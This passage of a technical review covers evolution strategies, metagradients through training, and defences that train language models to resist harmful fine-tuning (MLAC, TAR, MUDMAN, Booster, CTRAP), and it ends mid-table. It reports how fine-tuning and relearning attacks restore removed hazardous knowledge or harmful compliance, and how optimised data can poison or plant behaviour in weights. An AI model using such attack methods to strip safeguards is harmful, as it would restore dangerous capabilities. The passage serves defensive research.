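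Moudgil and colleagues trained their own optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours, using PES in 50-step segments. The inner runs lasted 100 to 2,000 steps and trained very small networks to classify 8-by-8-pixel images. They then used the optimizer to pretrain a language model with 1.3 billion weights, where it did better than a well-tuned version of Adam. The optimizer leaves the learning rate for the user to tune, which they consider important for its success on large models. Huang and colleagues improved on it with under 7 GPU-hours of training, although Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, still reached a lower loss at 1.3 billion weights.

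So an outer loop optimizing over tiny inner runs can sometimes produce something that helps a much larger run. But a general update rule is a favorable case. There is less reason to expect a safeguard for one model's weights, or the best attack on them, to transfer from a toy image classifier.

### Language models with billions of weights

Evolution strategies can also fine-tune language models directly. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight of models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using just 30 perturbed copies per step. On Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement-learning method reached 55.1%. The average gain across seven models was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the best reinforcement-learning method,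 even though they tuned that method separately for each model. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models of up to 32 billion weights.

By the variance formula, 30 perturbations of 7 billion weights give a gradient estimate whose noise is about 15,000 times as large as the gradient. Training can still make progress, because noise at right angles to the gradient does harm only in directions where the objective curves. The harm therefore depends on the sum of the curvatures over all directions. If that sum is 1,000 times the curvature along the gradient, the best step with these 30 perturbations is about 34 times shorter than with the exact gradient, whether the model has a million weights or a trillion.

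In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles. The model kept improving even though practically all of its perturbed copies did worse than it did. Because the model has so many parameters, all random perturbations have nearly the same length and lose about the same amount to curvature. The remaining differences between their scores still show which directions are better. A weighted sum of all 30 perturbations also worked better than a small step toward the best one.

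Researchers disagree about how general this success is. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct search over all the weights becomes "ineffective and unstable" at this scale and that the search space has to be smaller. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that even 30 copies can be more than necessary. It attributes failures with very few copies to the usual rescaling of scores to a fixed spread. With two copies, rescaling turns any difference in scores, large or trivial, into the same pair of numbers. Switching off rescaling fixed two-copy runs that had collapsed.

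### EGGROLL and very large populations

A GPU is inefficient when every copy has its own full set of perturbed weights, because it spends its time moving numbers instead of multiplying them. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced EGGROLL to fix this. It perturbs each $m \times n$ weight matrix by a low-rank product,

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}AB^\top,$$

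where $A$ has $r$ columns of length $m$ and $B$ has $r$ columns of length $n$. With $r = 1$ and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, each perturbation takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All copies share the multiplication by the original weights, and each adds its own cheap correction. The sum over many copies still isn't restricted to low rank.

EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batched inference. Sarkar and colleagues used it to pretrain a small language model that computes only with integers, with up to 1,048,576 copies per step. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by backpropagation with the same batch size. But training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the Transformer. They also fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 32 GPUs for 12 hours, raising its score on a 2024 mathematics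 competition from 13% to 30%.

Low rank has two possible drawbacks. One is bias, meaning that the average update need not be the gradient of any objective. Kaya and Hashemi construct an example in which rank-one updates move away from a maximum they should approach. But the bias vanishes on quadratic objectives, and on other objectives its leading term is proportional to $\sigma^2/r$. In small blocks of a real language model, the average update had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the backpropagated gradient, where 1 means the same direction.

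The other cost is extra noise. For one matrix, the factor $mn+1$ in the variance becomes

$$mn + 1 + \frac{2(m+n+1)}{r},$$

which at width 4,096 and rank one is an increase of only 0.098%. The dense method's huge variance is still there, and low rank barely adds to it.

Kaya and Hashemi also replace the antithetic partner's score with the average score of the other copies, so each direction needs one evaluation instead of two. In the same computing time, this raised a 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on school math problems from 71.2% to 79.1%. The saving would matter more in a bilevel problem, where every evaluation is a training run.

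### The cost when every score takes a training run

All of this language-model work is single-level. Scoring a perturbed copy requires only inference, because the copy just answers questions, whereas in the bilevel case each copy must first undergo the inner training. There appears to be no published experiment in which evolution strategies score whole fine-tuning runs of a large language model.

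*ES-MAML* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2019) is the closest precedent in form. Its method perturbs the starting weights of a reinforcement-learning agent, lets each perturbed copy adapt to a task, and scores the adapted copy. The method needs no second derivatives, and the agent can adapt by trial and error, without gradients. Song and colleagues report results competitive with gradient-based methods, but for small agents that adapt in one or a few steps.

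Searching over a handful of attack settings takes a feasible amount of compute. Suppose a verifier wants the strongest 100-step relearning test and tunes five settings, such as the learning rate and the mix of data. At 48 runs per outer step, 20 outer steps take 960 runs. At 30,000 tokens per training step, the average in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, these runs use 2.9 billion tokens, about ten times as many as that single attack. With so few settings, random search is a strong alternative, so evolution strategies are worth using only if they handle a jagged score better. The same number of runs also works if the attacker fine-tunes with reinforcement learning, although generating the model's answers would take additional compute.

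Optimizing all the starting weights is infeasible if the defender needs a reasonably accurate gradient, which takes 8 billion simulated attacks per outer step for a billion weights. But if 30 copies per outer step and 500 outer steps were enough, as in single-level fine-tuning, the total would be 15,000 attacks. At 500 steps each, these would process 225 billion tokens, less than 1% of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining data, so compute alone doesn't rule this out.

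The bigger worry is that an attack will leave too little signal to learn from. On the parabola with $sh = 0.01$, a 500-step attack leaves 0.7% of any change to the starting weight, so a perturbation of 0.001 shrinks to 0.000007. Dailey and colleagues found that a perturbation size of 0.001 worked well, but that progress was much slower at 0.0001 because noise in the scores hid the differences. Perturbations in some directions will survive an attack better than this, but the defender doesn't know in advance which directions. Larger perturbations may not solve this, because they can break the model. When Kaya and Hashemi raised the size from 0.001 to 0.004 in two small models, the average reward fell by 70% to 100%, and attacking a broken copy shows little about how a working model would hold up.

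EGGROLL would also lose most of its speed. Once an attack updates all the weights, each copy has its own full set and can no longer share the main multiplication. The copies might still share it if the simulated attacker trained only a low-rank adapter (a small add-on to frozen weights), but the defense would then be fitted to that kind of attacker.

A defender could more realistically search far fewer directions, as *Hyper-ES* recommends for ordinary fine-tuning. The defender could produce 20 candidate changes to the weights with methods that need less compute, then use evolution strategies to set how much of each to apply. Each outer step would take 168 simulated attacks for an error of one half, and the result could be no better than the best combination of those 20 changes.

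## Demonstrations: how far gradients through training have been taken

The largest experiments with gradients through training were not about safety. Nearly all aimed to choose or write better training data, and none tuned a model's starting weights. Their results show which model sizes and horizons are feasible, but training data is easier to tune than the weights a defender releases, because data affects the loss at every step that uses it.

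### Metasmoothness

A metagradient is a slope at one point, and it helps the outer loop only if the slope stays about the same over the distance the outer loop moves. Engstrom and colleagues turn this into a number. Write $f(z)$ for the score of the model trained with metaparameter $z$, pick a direction $v$ and a small distance $h$, and compare the slope at two neighboring points:

$$\Delta(z) = \frac{f(z+hv) - f(z)}{h}, \qquad S = \left|\frac{\Delta(z+hv) - \Delta(z)}{h}\right|.$$

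A small $S$ means the slope changes slowly. If the gradient never changes faster than $\beta$ per unit of distance, a downhill step of $1/\beta$ times the gradient lowers $f$ unless the gradient is zero. For the parabola $z^2/2$, $\beta$ is 1 and a single step reaches the bottom. Adding the ripples $0.01\sin(1000z)$, as in the example for evolution strategies, raises $\beta$ to 10,001, so the guaranteed step is about ten thousand times shorter.

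To judge a training recipe before settling on a score, Engstrom and colleagues use the three-run test already described, which compares trained weights instead of scores. The three runs set the metaparameters to $z$, $z+hv$ and $z+2hv$. Each weight gets $+1$ if it moves in the same direction from the first run to the second and from the second to the third, and $-1$ if it reverses. The metasmoothness is the average of these values, with each weight counting in proportion to the distance between its values in the first and third runs, and it ranges from $-1$ to 1. If one weight goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 1 to 0.5, the metasmoothness is $(2 - 0.5)/2.5 = 0.6$.

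This test needs no metagradient, so errors in the gradient code can't distort it. But it checks only one random direction, and it doesn't count a weight that jumps away and comes straight back.

Engstrom and colleagues measured how smooth training was under many recipes for a small image classifier, using the pixels of 1,000 training images as metaparameters. Putting the normalization layers before the nonlinear functions and scaling down the final outputs mattered most, though batch size also had an effect. For a language model trained with Adam, the learning rate and the small constant under the square root had to be chosen together, because a poor choice of either made training rough.

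They then used metagradients to alter the pixels to raise each classifier's validation loss. Metasmoothness strongly predicted how well this worked. Ordinary recipes also often produce infinite metagradients. Together, these results are good evidence that a long-horizon metagradient needs a smooth recipe, although the comparison between recipes covers only one small architecture.

### Choosing data for CLIP and Gemma

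Engstrom and colleagues mainly use metagradients to choose how many copies of each candidate example to put in a training set. Whole-number counts have no gradient, so at one chosen training step they add the loss of every candidate example, each multiplied by its own weight, set to zero. This leaves training unchanged, but the metagradient with respect to each weight shows whether a little more of that example would have helped. The outer loop then adds or removes a copy of each example in a random part of the pool, according to the sign of its metagradient, and trains again.

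Because the example weights are applied at a single step, the backward pass can stop there. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, training lasts 3,125 steps and the weights are applied at step 2,800, so the gradient covers about 325 steps. The gradient is exact for a change made at that step, but the outer loop uses it to estimate the effect of adding an example throughout training.

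The CLIP experiment used DataComp-small, a competition in which everyone trains with the same recipe but chooses their own data from a pool of 12.8 million image-caption pairs. The final score is an average over 38 tasks. Metagradient descent improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on random data, and it needed only a few outer steps to move ahead. Engstrom and colleagues computed its outer score on the training sets of 27 of those tasks, which they kept separate from the test questions.

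For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the training data was selected from 270,679 instruction examples, and only a low-rank adapter (LoRA) was trained. The data weights were introduced 150 steps before the end of training.

| Training data | MMLU (general knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Chosen by LESS, an earlier method | 41.8% | 35.2% |
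| Chosen by metagradient descent | 42.5% | 36.7% |

The gains are small. The 1.5-point gain on BBH is about 14 more correct answers out of 920, which could be luck. The MMLU gain is about 240 more out of 18,721, which is less likely to be luck. The outer loop set hundreds of thousands of counts using only 57 target examples for MMLU and 23 for BBH, and Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting.

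Engstrom and colleagues also report that differentiating a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass itself. Their code needs 32-bit arithmetic and can't use FlashAttention, which speeds up ordinary training. Outer steps also have to run one after another. In a separate experiment, 50 outer steps found a learning-rate schedule for the image classifier as good as the best from a grid of hundreds, but a grid search can run on many machines at once. They advise against using metagradients for tuning only a few hyperparameters.

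### DataRater's two-step window

Backpropagating through hundreds of training steps may not be necessary. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains a network with 50 million parameters to rate text by how much it helps a language model learn. Texts with higher ratings get more weight in each batch. The outer loop adjusts the rating network to lower the language model's loss on held-out text, by backpropagating through two training steps. The researchers also tried one, four and eight steps, and found that two worked about as well as four or eight.

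The inner models had 400 million weights each. Eight trained at once, and averaging their updates to the rating network made the metagradient more stable. Each inner model kept training from one outer step to the next, with occasional restarts, so the short window usually came at the end of a longer run. Truncation should do little harm to data weights in this arrangement.

Calian and colleagues tested their learned metaparameters by training new models from scratch on the filtered data, which avoids the risk that warm-started models hide a failure in the metaparameters. On the Pile and a lightly filtered version of the web dataset C4, models with a billion weights matched the performance of unfiltered training with much less compute. The largest reduction was 46.6%, after counting the compute used to rate the text. On the standard version of C4, which is already strictly filtered, the improvement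 was minor, and on some measures the filtered runs never caught up with the ordinary run.

Training the rating network took about 58% of the compute used to train a single billion-weight model. At the largest saving, training two such models would save enough compute to make up for this.

### BLISS and BLADE

Another way to reach larger models is to compute second derivatives only on a small proxy model, as *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does. A score network the same size as the proxy weights the training examples, and the proxy trains on them. *BLISS* uses implicit differentiation to adjust the scores so that the proxy does better on validation text. It approximates the inverse Hessian with three gradient steps, which is roughly equivalent to backpropagating through three training steps. The score network then ranks the whole pool of training data, and the large model trains on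 the top 20%.

The proxy for a target model with a billion weights had 160 million. The bilevel part took 1.3% of the total compute, and ranking the pool took 7.8%. After training on 25 billion tokens, the target model averaged 47.9% accuracy on nine tests, compared with 47.5% for MATES, an earlier influence-based method, and 46.4% for random data. The standard errors for the individual tests imply an error of about 0.45 points in each average, so the lead over MATES may be chance. Hao and colleagues also report that the model reached MATES's final performance 1.7 times faster.

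*BLADE* (2026) uses a penalty method like ScaleBiO's, so it needs no second derivatives, but it selects individual tokens instead of weighting whole data sources. One copy of the model trains on the selected tokens. Every 1,000 steps, a second copy starts from the first one's weights and trains for 300 steps on both training and validation data. *BLADE* then keeps the 60% of tokens on which the second copy has the largest advantage over the first.

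For Llama-2-7B, this gave an average score of 43.8% on nine tests, mostly of math. Training on all the data gave 33.8%, and the best alternative, which compares the model with a fixed reference copy, gave 41.1%. The run took about 40 hours on eight H100 GPUs, 42% longer than training on all the data.

This is a large gain, but it is little evidence of how accurately the method estimates a metagradient. The theory requires the penalty strength $\rho$ to grow without limit, but the experiments set it to 1. On the one-weight parabola, that setting keeps half of the true gradient when the curvature is 1 and only 1% when it is 0.01. Given the gain, a rough estimate can evidently be good enough for choosing tokens.

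### Writing data to order

In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) used metagradients as rewards. A language model with a billion parameters rewrote Wikipedia articles, a target model trained on the results, and the metagradient for each text's weight was the reward for writing that text. Without metagradients, each training run would yield only one reward for the entire dataset.

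One experiment took the gradient through a complete 96-step training run of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. After 200 outer steps, training on the rewritten articles changed GPT-2's weights so that the signs of the changes in one 21-by-21 patch formed a scannable QR code. Each outer step used 98,304 rewritten articles, or nearly 20 million in total, and the experiment was too expensive to run more than once.

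A smaller version of the experiment, with a 42-pixel picture, compared training the writer with gradients through 1, 8 and 96 steps. Each setting used the same total number of texts and was tested on a 96-step run. Only the 96-step gradient got every pixel right, and only on the second attempt. Longer horizons generally made progress steadier but only weakly affected the final result. When the goal was to shrink GPT-2's output weights, the one-step version stopped improving early.

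Thrush and colleagues had enough compute for only one inner step when the target was a billion-weight Llama model. The writer still learned to switch to German, Spanish, French or Italian, although its instructions never mentioned a language and the reward was only the target model's loss on text in that language. It also learned to write a particular 32-character identifier that appeared nowhere in its instructions.

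All of this worked when the simulated training used Adam. With plain gradient descent, the pictures and the language switch failed, even after the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates. A one-step calculation suggests why the optimizer matters so much. Under plain gradient descent, an example's metagradient depends on the dot product of its gradient with that of the outer score. Adam's first step instead moves each weight in proportion to $g/\sqrt{g^2 + r}$, where $g$ is the batch's gradient for that weight and $r$ is the small constant under the root. The effect of adding a little to $g$ is therefore proportional to

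$$\frac{r}{(g^2+r)^{3/2}}.$$

This is largest when $g$ is close to zero, where the examples nearly cancel out and one more can change which way the weight moves. At $g = 10\sqrt{r}$, it is about a thousand times smaller. The same text can therefore get very different rewards under the two optimizers.

### Gradients for many tests at once

One backward pass through training gives the metagradient of one score, so a developer who wants to know which data influenced 1,000 different answers would need 1,000 passes with MAGIC. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces that number by using the linearity of differentiation. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of the answers' gradients gives the same weighted sum of their metagradients. A forward-mode pass then measures how much each answer's metagradient overlaps with that sum. After a modest number of these paired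 passes, the program estimates each metagradient by its projection onto the space spanned by these sums.

How well this works depends on how much the answers have in common. If the combinations capture half of the squared length of an answer's metagradient, the resulting predictions should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$ with the results of retraining, assuming the exact metagradient would predict them perfectly. The paper gives two ways to choose the combinations, one for estimating the whole set of metagradients and one that treats every answer as equally important. Each beat the alternatives at its own task, on a small image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights. Both still need a smooth, deterministic training run, and neither reduces the compute needed for an individual pass.

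### How size, horizon and exactness trade off

| Work | Model differentiated | Inner steps covered | Exact? | Outer steps or compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, learning rates | Small image classifier | Whole run | Yes | 50 steps | Matched a grid search |
| Engstrom and colleagues, CLIP | About 150 million weights | 325 of 3,125 | Yes, for a change at one step | A few steps to beat earlier methods | About twice the previous best gain over random data |
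| Engstrom and colleagues, Gemma-2B | Adapter on 2 billion weights | Last 150 | Yes, for a change at one step | Backward steps take 2–3 times the usual operations | MMLU up 1.3 points, BBH up 1.5 |
| Calian and colleagues | Eight models of 400 million | 2 | No, truncated | 58% of one billion-weight training run | Up to 46.6% less compute at a billion weights |
| Hao and colleagues | Proxy of 160 million | None (implicit) | No | 3,000 steps per round, $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations in total | 47.9%, against 46.4% for random data |
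| *BLADE* | 7 billion | None (penalty) | No | 5,000 steps, about 317 GPU-hours including training | 43.8%, against 33.8% for all the data |
| Thrush and colleagues, GPT-2 | 124 million | 96, the whole run | Yes | 200 steps | QR code in the weights |
| Thrush and colleagues, Llama | 1 billion | 1, the whole run | Yes | 120 to 360 steps | Changed language, wrote the identifier |
| *Sketched Metadifferentiation* | 92 million | Whole run | Estimates built from exact passes | No outer loop | Beat other estimates |

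Exact gradients have been taken through the longest runs on the smallest models. In their data-poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through an entire training run of an image classifier, about 2,000 to 3,000 steps. The runs were 325 steps for CLIP and 150 for Gemma-2B. The Gemma run was also easier than the model's size suggests because only the adapter's weights were trained, which kept each saved optimizer state small. Thrush and colleagues differentiated through only one step when training all the weights of a billion-weight model. The experiment with a 7-billion-weight model did not differentiate through training.

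Kemaev and colleagues computed gradients for models of up to 16 billion weights, but only through two steps, to measure memory use. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no larger demonstration of an exact gradient through a long run. The September work on sketching reduces the number of passes rather than using a larger model.

These figures reflect academic budgets as well as the difficulty of the problem, so they don't show the most that is possible. REPLAY's memory needs grow slowly enough that a large developer could go well beyond 150 steps on a 2-billion-weight model. But DeepSeek-V4 has about 800 times as many weights as Gemma-2B, and the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried ran for about 67 times as many steps as the Gemma gradient covered.

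### Learning on a small model and using the result on a large one

A developer could avoid much of this computation by running the outer loop on a small model and transferring the result. For data selection, this partly works. Calian and colleagues trained their rating network using models with 400 million weights, and the network helped models with 50 million to a billion weights. The best share of data to discard was also the same at every size. Hao and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on data selected for their billion-weight model. It reached 49.0%, compared with 47.6% for MATES.

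Unlike those two experiments, *BLADE* compares transferred data with data chosen for the larger model itself. Llama-2-7B scored 32.3% with randomly chosen tokens, 37.2% with tokens chosen by a 1.1-billion-weight model, and 43.8% with tokens chosen by the 7-billion-weight model. Transfer therefore kept about 43% of the gain over random selection. The paper's explanation is that a small model may reject text as noise when the text is only too hard for it, even though a larger model could have learned from it.

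Similarity between the two models also seems to matter. When Hao and colleagues removed a term that keeps the proxy's predictions close to the large model's, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

Transfer to larger models is plausible for data because some text is bad for any model. The DataRater network gave low ratings to garbled encodings, scanning errors and irrelevant material. But nobody can copy a small model's tamper-resistant weights into a larger one. A defender could reuse the settings of the defense, such as the mix of simulated attacks, but would still have to run the outer loop on the large model.

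### When the attacker chooses the recipe

A defender who simulates an attacker's fine-tuning controls only some of the settings that make training smooth. The network's width and the position of its normalization layers come with the released weights, and an attacker would find them hard to change. But the attacker chooses the batch size, learning rate, optimizer and the constant inside Adam's square root.

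Data optimized on a smooth simulation of training may still work in a real run that is less smooth. Engstrom and colleagues optimized poisoned images on a smooth training recipe, where they lowered the classifier's accuracy by 14 points. The same images lowered accuracy by 10 points when added to the training set of an ordinary classifier. Thrush and colleagues optimized texts for a single training step, and the texts still worked in a run of about 150 steps, with different software and on a sister model. That model's perplexity on Spanish text fell from 163 to 20.

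The benefit was smaller when the simulation and the real training used different optimizers. When the simulation used plain gradient descent and the real training used Adam, the target model's perplexity on German text fell from 134 to 99. When both used Adam, it fell to 64.

In all of these tests, though, the real training recipe was fixed in advance, and nobody was trying to defeat the optimized data. An attacker can try many recipes and keep whichever removes the safeguard. A defender could average metagradients over many simulated recipes, but each recipe requires another pass through training, and the least smooth ones would still give useless gradients.

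## Defenders' own experiments: training models to withstand simulated fine-tuning

Several teams have trained models to resist tampering, even though it is hard to simulate an attacker who can pick any fine-tuning recipe. During training, they run a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, score the result, and change the original weights so that the next attack does worse. For language models with a billion weights or more, they have done this without computing a gradient through the attack.

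### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues wanted to release models that an attacker could not easily adapt to a chosen harmful task. Their demanding standard was that the attacker should do no better than by starting from random weights.

Henderson and colleagues call their algorithm MLAC, for meta-learned adversarial censoring. At each outer step, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for up to 16 steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights to raise the attacker's loss, averaged over those steps, while keeping the loss on a useful task low. It also trains the attacker's learning rate and final layer to lower the attacker's loss, so the attack improves along with the defense. They used a software library for differentiating through training steps, which was practical because their model, BERT-tiny, has only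 about 4 million weights.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on short professional biographies. The model had to stay good at recognizing a person's profession but become useless for identifying gender. After 50,000 outer steps, an attacker tried 50 fine-tuning setups of up to 1,000 steps each and could tune them on the test data, but still did only about as well as with a randomly initialized model. Simulating 16 steps was therefore enough to resist an attack about 60 times longer, at least on this small task. When they removed the simulated attack and only trained the model to hide gender in its current representations, the defense had no visible effect.

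Maximizing an attacker's loss can still leave a model useful to the attacker. In a task with two classes, a model that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the attacker only has to swap the labels. MLAC prevents this by recalibrating the attacker's outputs before scoring them. Researchers later ran into a related problem with language models.

### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea to Llama-3-8B, a chat model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR, appeared in 2024 and at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. It is the starting point for much of the present work, which either builds on TAR or uses it as a comparison. For hazardous knowledge, it works as follows:

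1. Install an ordinary safeguard. This one trains the model to turn each token of hazardous text into a fixed random vector inside the network, while still predicting harmless text normally.
2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning all the weights for 64 steps, using one of six combinations of data and learning rate.
3. At points along the attack, compute the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the attacker did not train on.
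4. Go back to the starting weights and compute the gradient of a retain loss. This loss combines the prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal representations of it.
5. Update the starting weights with both gradients, and repeat from step 2 for 750 outer steps.

With $w_t$ for the weights after $t$ attack steps, and $n$ for the number of points scored, the update for biosecurity is

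$$w_0 \leftarrow w_0 - s\left[\,4\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(w_t) + \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(w_0)\right].$$

TAR computes the first gradient at $w_t$ but applies it to $w_0$. This first-order approximation is biased because it ignores how changing $w_0$ would change the attack.

Scoring several points along one attack saves a lot of compute. If TAR scores the model every four steps, a 64-step attack also serves as 16 attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps. Running them separately would take 544 steps. Using these attacks prepares the defender for an attacker who stops early as well as one who continues, although the attacks are not independent.

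Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight A100 GPUs but do not say for how long. They had to move the outer optimizer's running averages off the GPUs to make room for those of the simulated attacker's optimizer. With one simulated attack per outer step, 750 outer steps require 48,000 attack steps, the same number as in 96 full attacks of 500 steps each.

### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's loss

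The obvious tamper-resistance loss is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, as in MLAC. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the loss then fell quickly and stayed low. They had capped the loss at the value for uniform guessing, so unbounded growth alone doesn't explain the failure.

Tamirisa and colleagues got much better results by maximizing the *entropy* of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. By the end of training, entropy stayed high throughout the 64-step attack. They explain that the aim is to keep the attacker's loss flat at a high level, whereas the reversed loss only raises the attacker's loss at the start of the attack.

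A small calculation suggests why the reversed loss neglects the later steps. Suppose a certain word comes next 80% of the time in hazardous text, and the model gives it probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is an adjustable number. The slopes with respect to $u$ are

$$\text{attacker's average loss: } p - 0.8, \qquad \text{entropy (two outcomes): } -u\,p(1-p).$$

Once the attacker has learned the right frequency, $p$ is 0.8 and the first slope is zero, so a defender who maximizes the attacker's loss gets no gradient from that point in the attack. The entropy slope is still $-0.22$, so a defender who maximizes entropy would still lower $u$. The reversed loss therefore provides a strong gradient early in the attack and very little later, which matches what Tamirisa and colleagues saw.

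### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for weapons-related expertise, and general knowledge with MMLU. Random guessing gets 25% on both. They attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the other two models in 24, usually for 500 steps, and averaged the results. LLMU was the strongest of the four other unlearning methods they tested.

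| Subject | Model | General knowledge before attack | Hazardous knowledge before attack | Hazardous knowledge after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | LLMU | 67.0% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
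| | LLMU | 66.1% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The simulated attacks provide most of the protection. When a model had only the initial safeguard, an attack raised its biosecurity accuracy to 61.6%. As Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, a real attacker's loss also stayed high for longer.

General knowledge fell by 12.6 points in the biosecurity model, a large drop for a model meant to be useful. Giving the tamper-resistance loss a quarter as much weight reduced the drop to 4.8 points, and accuracy after attack was 39.9%.

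It is also doubtful that TAR removes hazardous knowledge selectively. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, about as bad as choosing at random among 1,100 tokens. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when an attack failed to restore hazardous knowledge, the attacked model's general accuracy was low too. They count this as a success because a broken model is no use to an attacker. However, honest users could break the model by accident if their data overlaps with the hazardous text. Fine-tuning on economics was safe, raising economics scores by 5 points and leaving biosecurity accuracy at 30.1%.

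The results for refusing harmful requests are much weaker. For this task, the tamper-resistance loss rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. Tamirisa and colleagues ran only 100 outer steps. After fine-tuning on 541 harmful conversations, TAR complied with 63.9% of harmful requests in a jailbreak test, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. TAR's score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Even before the attack, TAR complied with 31.4% of the requests, over twice the original model's 14.7%.

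### MUDMAN and dormant circuits

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that simulated attacks help because ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of a network that hold the unwanted knowledge but leaves them intact. Suppose such a circuit computes $c$ and the network multiplies it by a gate $g$. The gradient for the circuit's weights is proportional to $g$, so once unlearning has closed the gate, that gradient vanishes and further training can't erase the circuit. A simulated attack reopens the gate, so the gradient computed at the attacked weights is nonzero for the circuit and can be used to erase it.

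If this is right, it would help explain why a biased first-order gradient can still be useful. The defender would need the simulated attack mainly to locate the knowledge, which doesn't require predicting how the attack would respond to new starting weights. Sondej and colleagues did not test the hypothesis directly.

MUDMAN trains a single attacker alongside the main model. Each round updates the attacker once, computes an unlearning gradient at the attacker's weights, and applies that gradient to the main model. Periodically, the attacker restarts from the main model's current weights. This takes far less compute per outer step than running a fresh 64-step attack, but the two sets of weights drift apart between restarts.

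The biggest change is *disruption masking*. For each weight, MUDMAN applies the unlearning gradient only if it has the same sign as a running average of the gradient on harmless data. This blocks updates that would harm general ability, leaving less damage to repair. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length, because it otherwise shrinks late in training.

On models with 14 million to 1 billion weights, MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%, but this TAR had been adapted to omit its initial safeguard and use the same single loop as MUDMAN. Disruption masking accounted for most of the improvement. The simulated attacker clearly helped in the biosecurity test, but removing it made no significant difference in some of the other tests. Sondej and colleagues also searched hundreds of settings for those that did best after a fixed relearning run, then reported results from the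 same kind of run, so they tuned the defense to the attack they used to evaluate it.

### Attacks of one step or a fixed size

Simulating just one attack step takes much less compute. Booster, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, adds a penalty for how much one harmful step would lower the harmful loss $h$:

$$h(w) - h\!\left(w - r\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right).$$

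The step always has length $r$. For small $r$, the penalty is about $r\lVert\nabla h\rVert$, so Booster favors weights at which harmful data produces a small gradient. Each update takes three gradient computations, because the method treats the step's direction as independent of $w$.

This shortcut is much more accurate here than in TAR. The simulated step is approximately the most harmful one of its length, so by Danskin's theorem the defender can hold it constant. However, a real attacker can go beyond that length.

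Huang and colleagues designed Booster for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. The company chooses the optimizer and learning rate, so an attacker has much less freedom than someone who has downloaded the weights. On models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Booster lowered the average harmfulness score by up to 17% compared with one earlier defense and up to 20% compared with another.

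*CTRAP* (2025) also simulates a single harmful update, but it aims to make the attacked model stop working. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it trains the model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token after the simulated update. In CTRAP's own tests, the model's general ability collapsed as harmful fine-tuning continued but stayed intact during harmless fine-tuning. When the two were mixed, the model learned harmful behavior more slowly and also collapsed more slowly.

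Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, model the attack as the worst change to the weights within a distance $\rho$, rather than as an explicit training run. They train the model to stay unlearned after that change. Under a linear approximation of the loss, the worst change is a step of length $\rho$ along the gradient of the unlearning loss, so it can be computed directly. This method applies sharpness-aware minimization, a known technique for finding flat regions of a loss, to unlearning.

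Fan and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on biosecurity questions was about 26% after unlearning. The attacks were small, using 20 to 60 examples of the removed text.

| Unlearning method | One pass over 20 examples | Three passes over 20 examples | One pass over 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43% | 63% | 63% |
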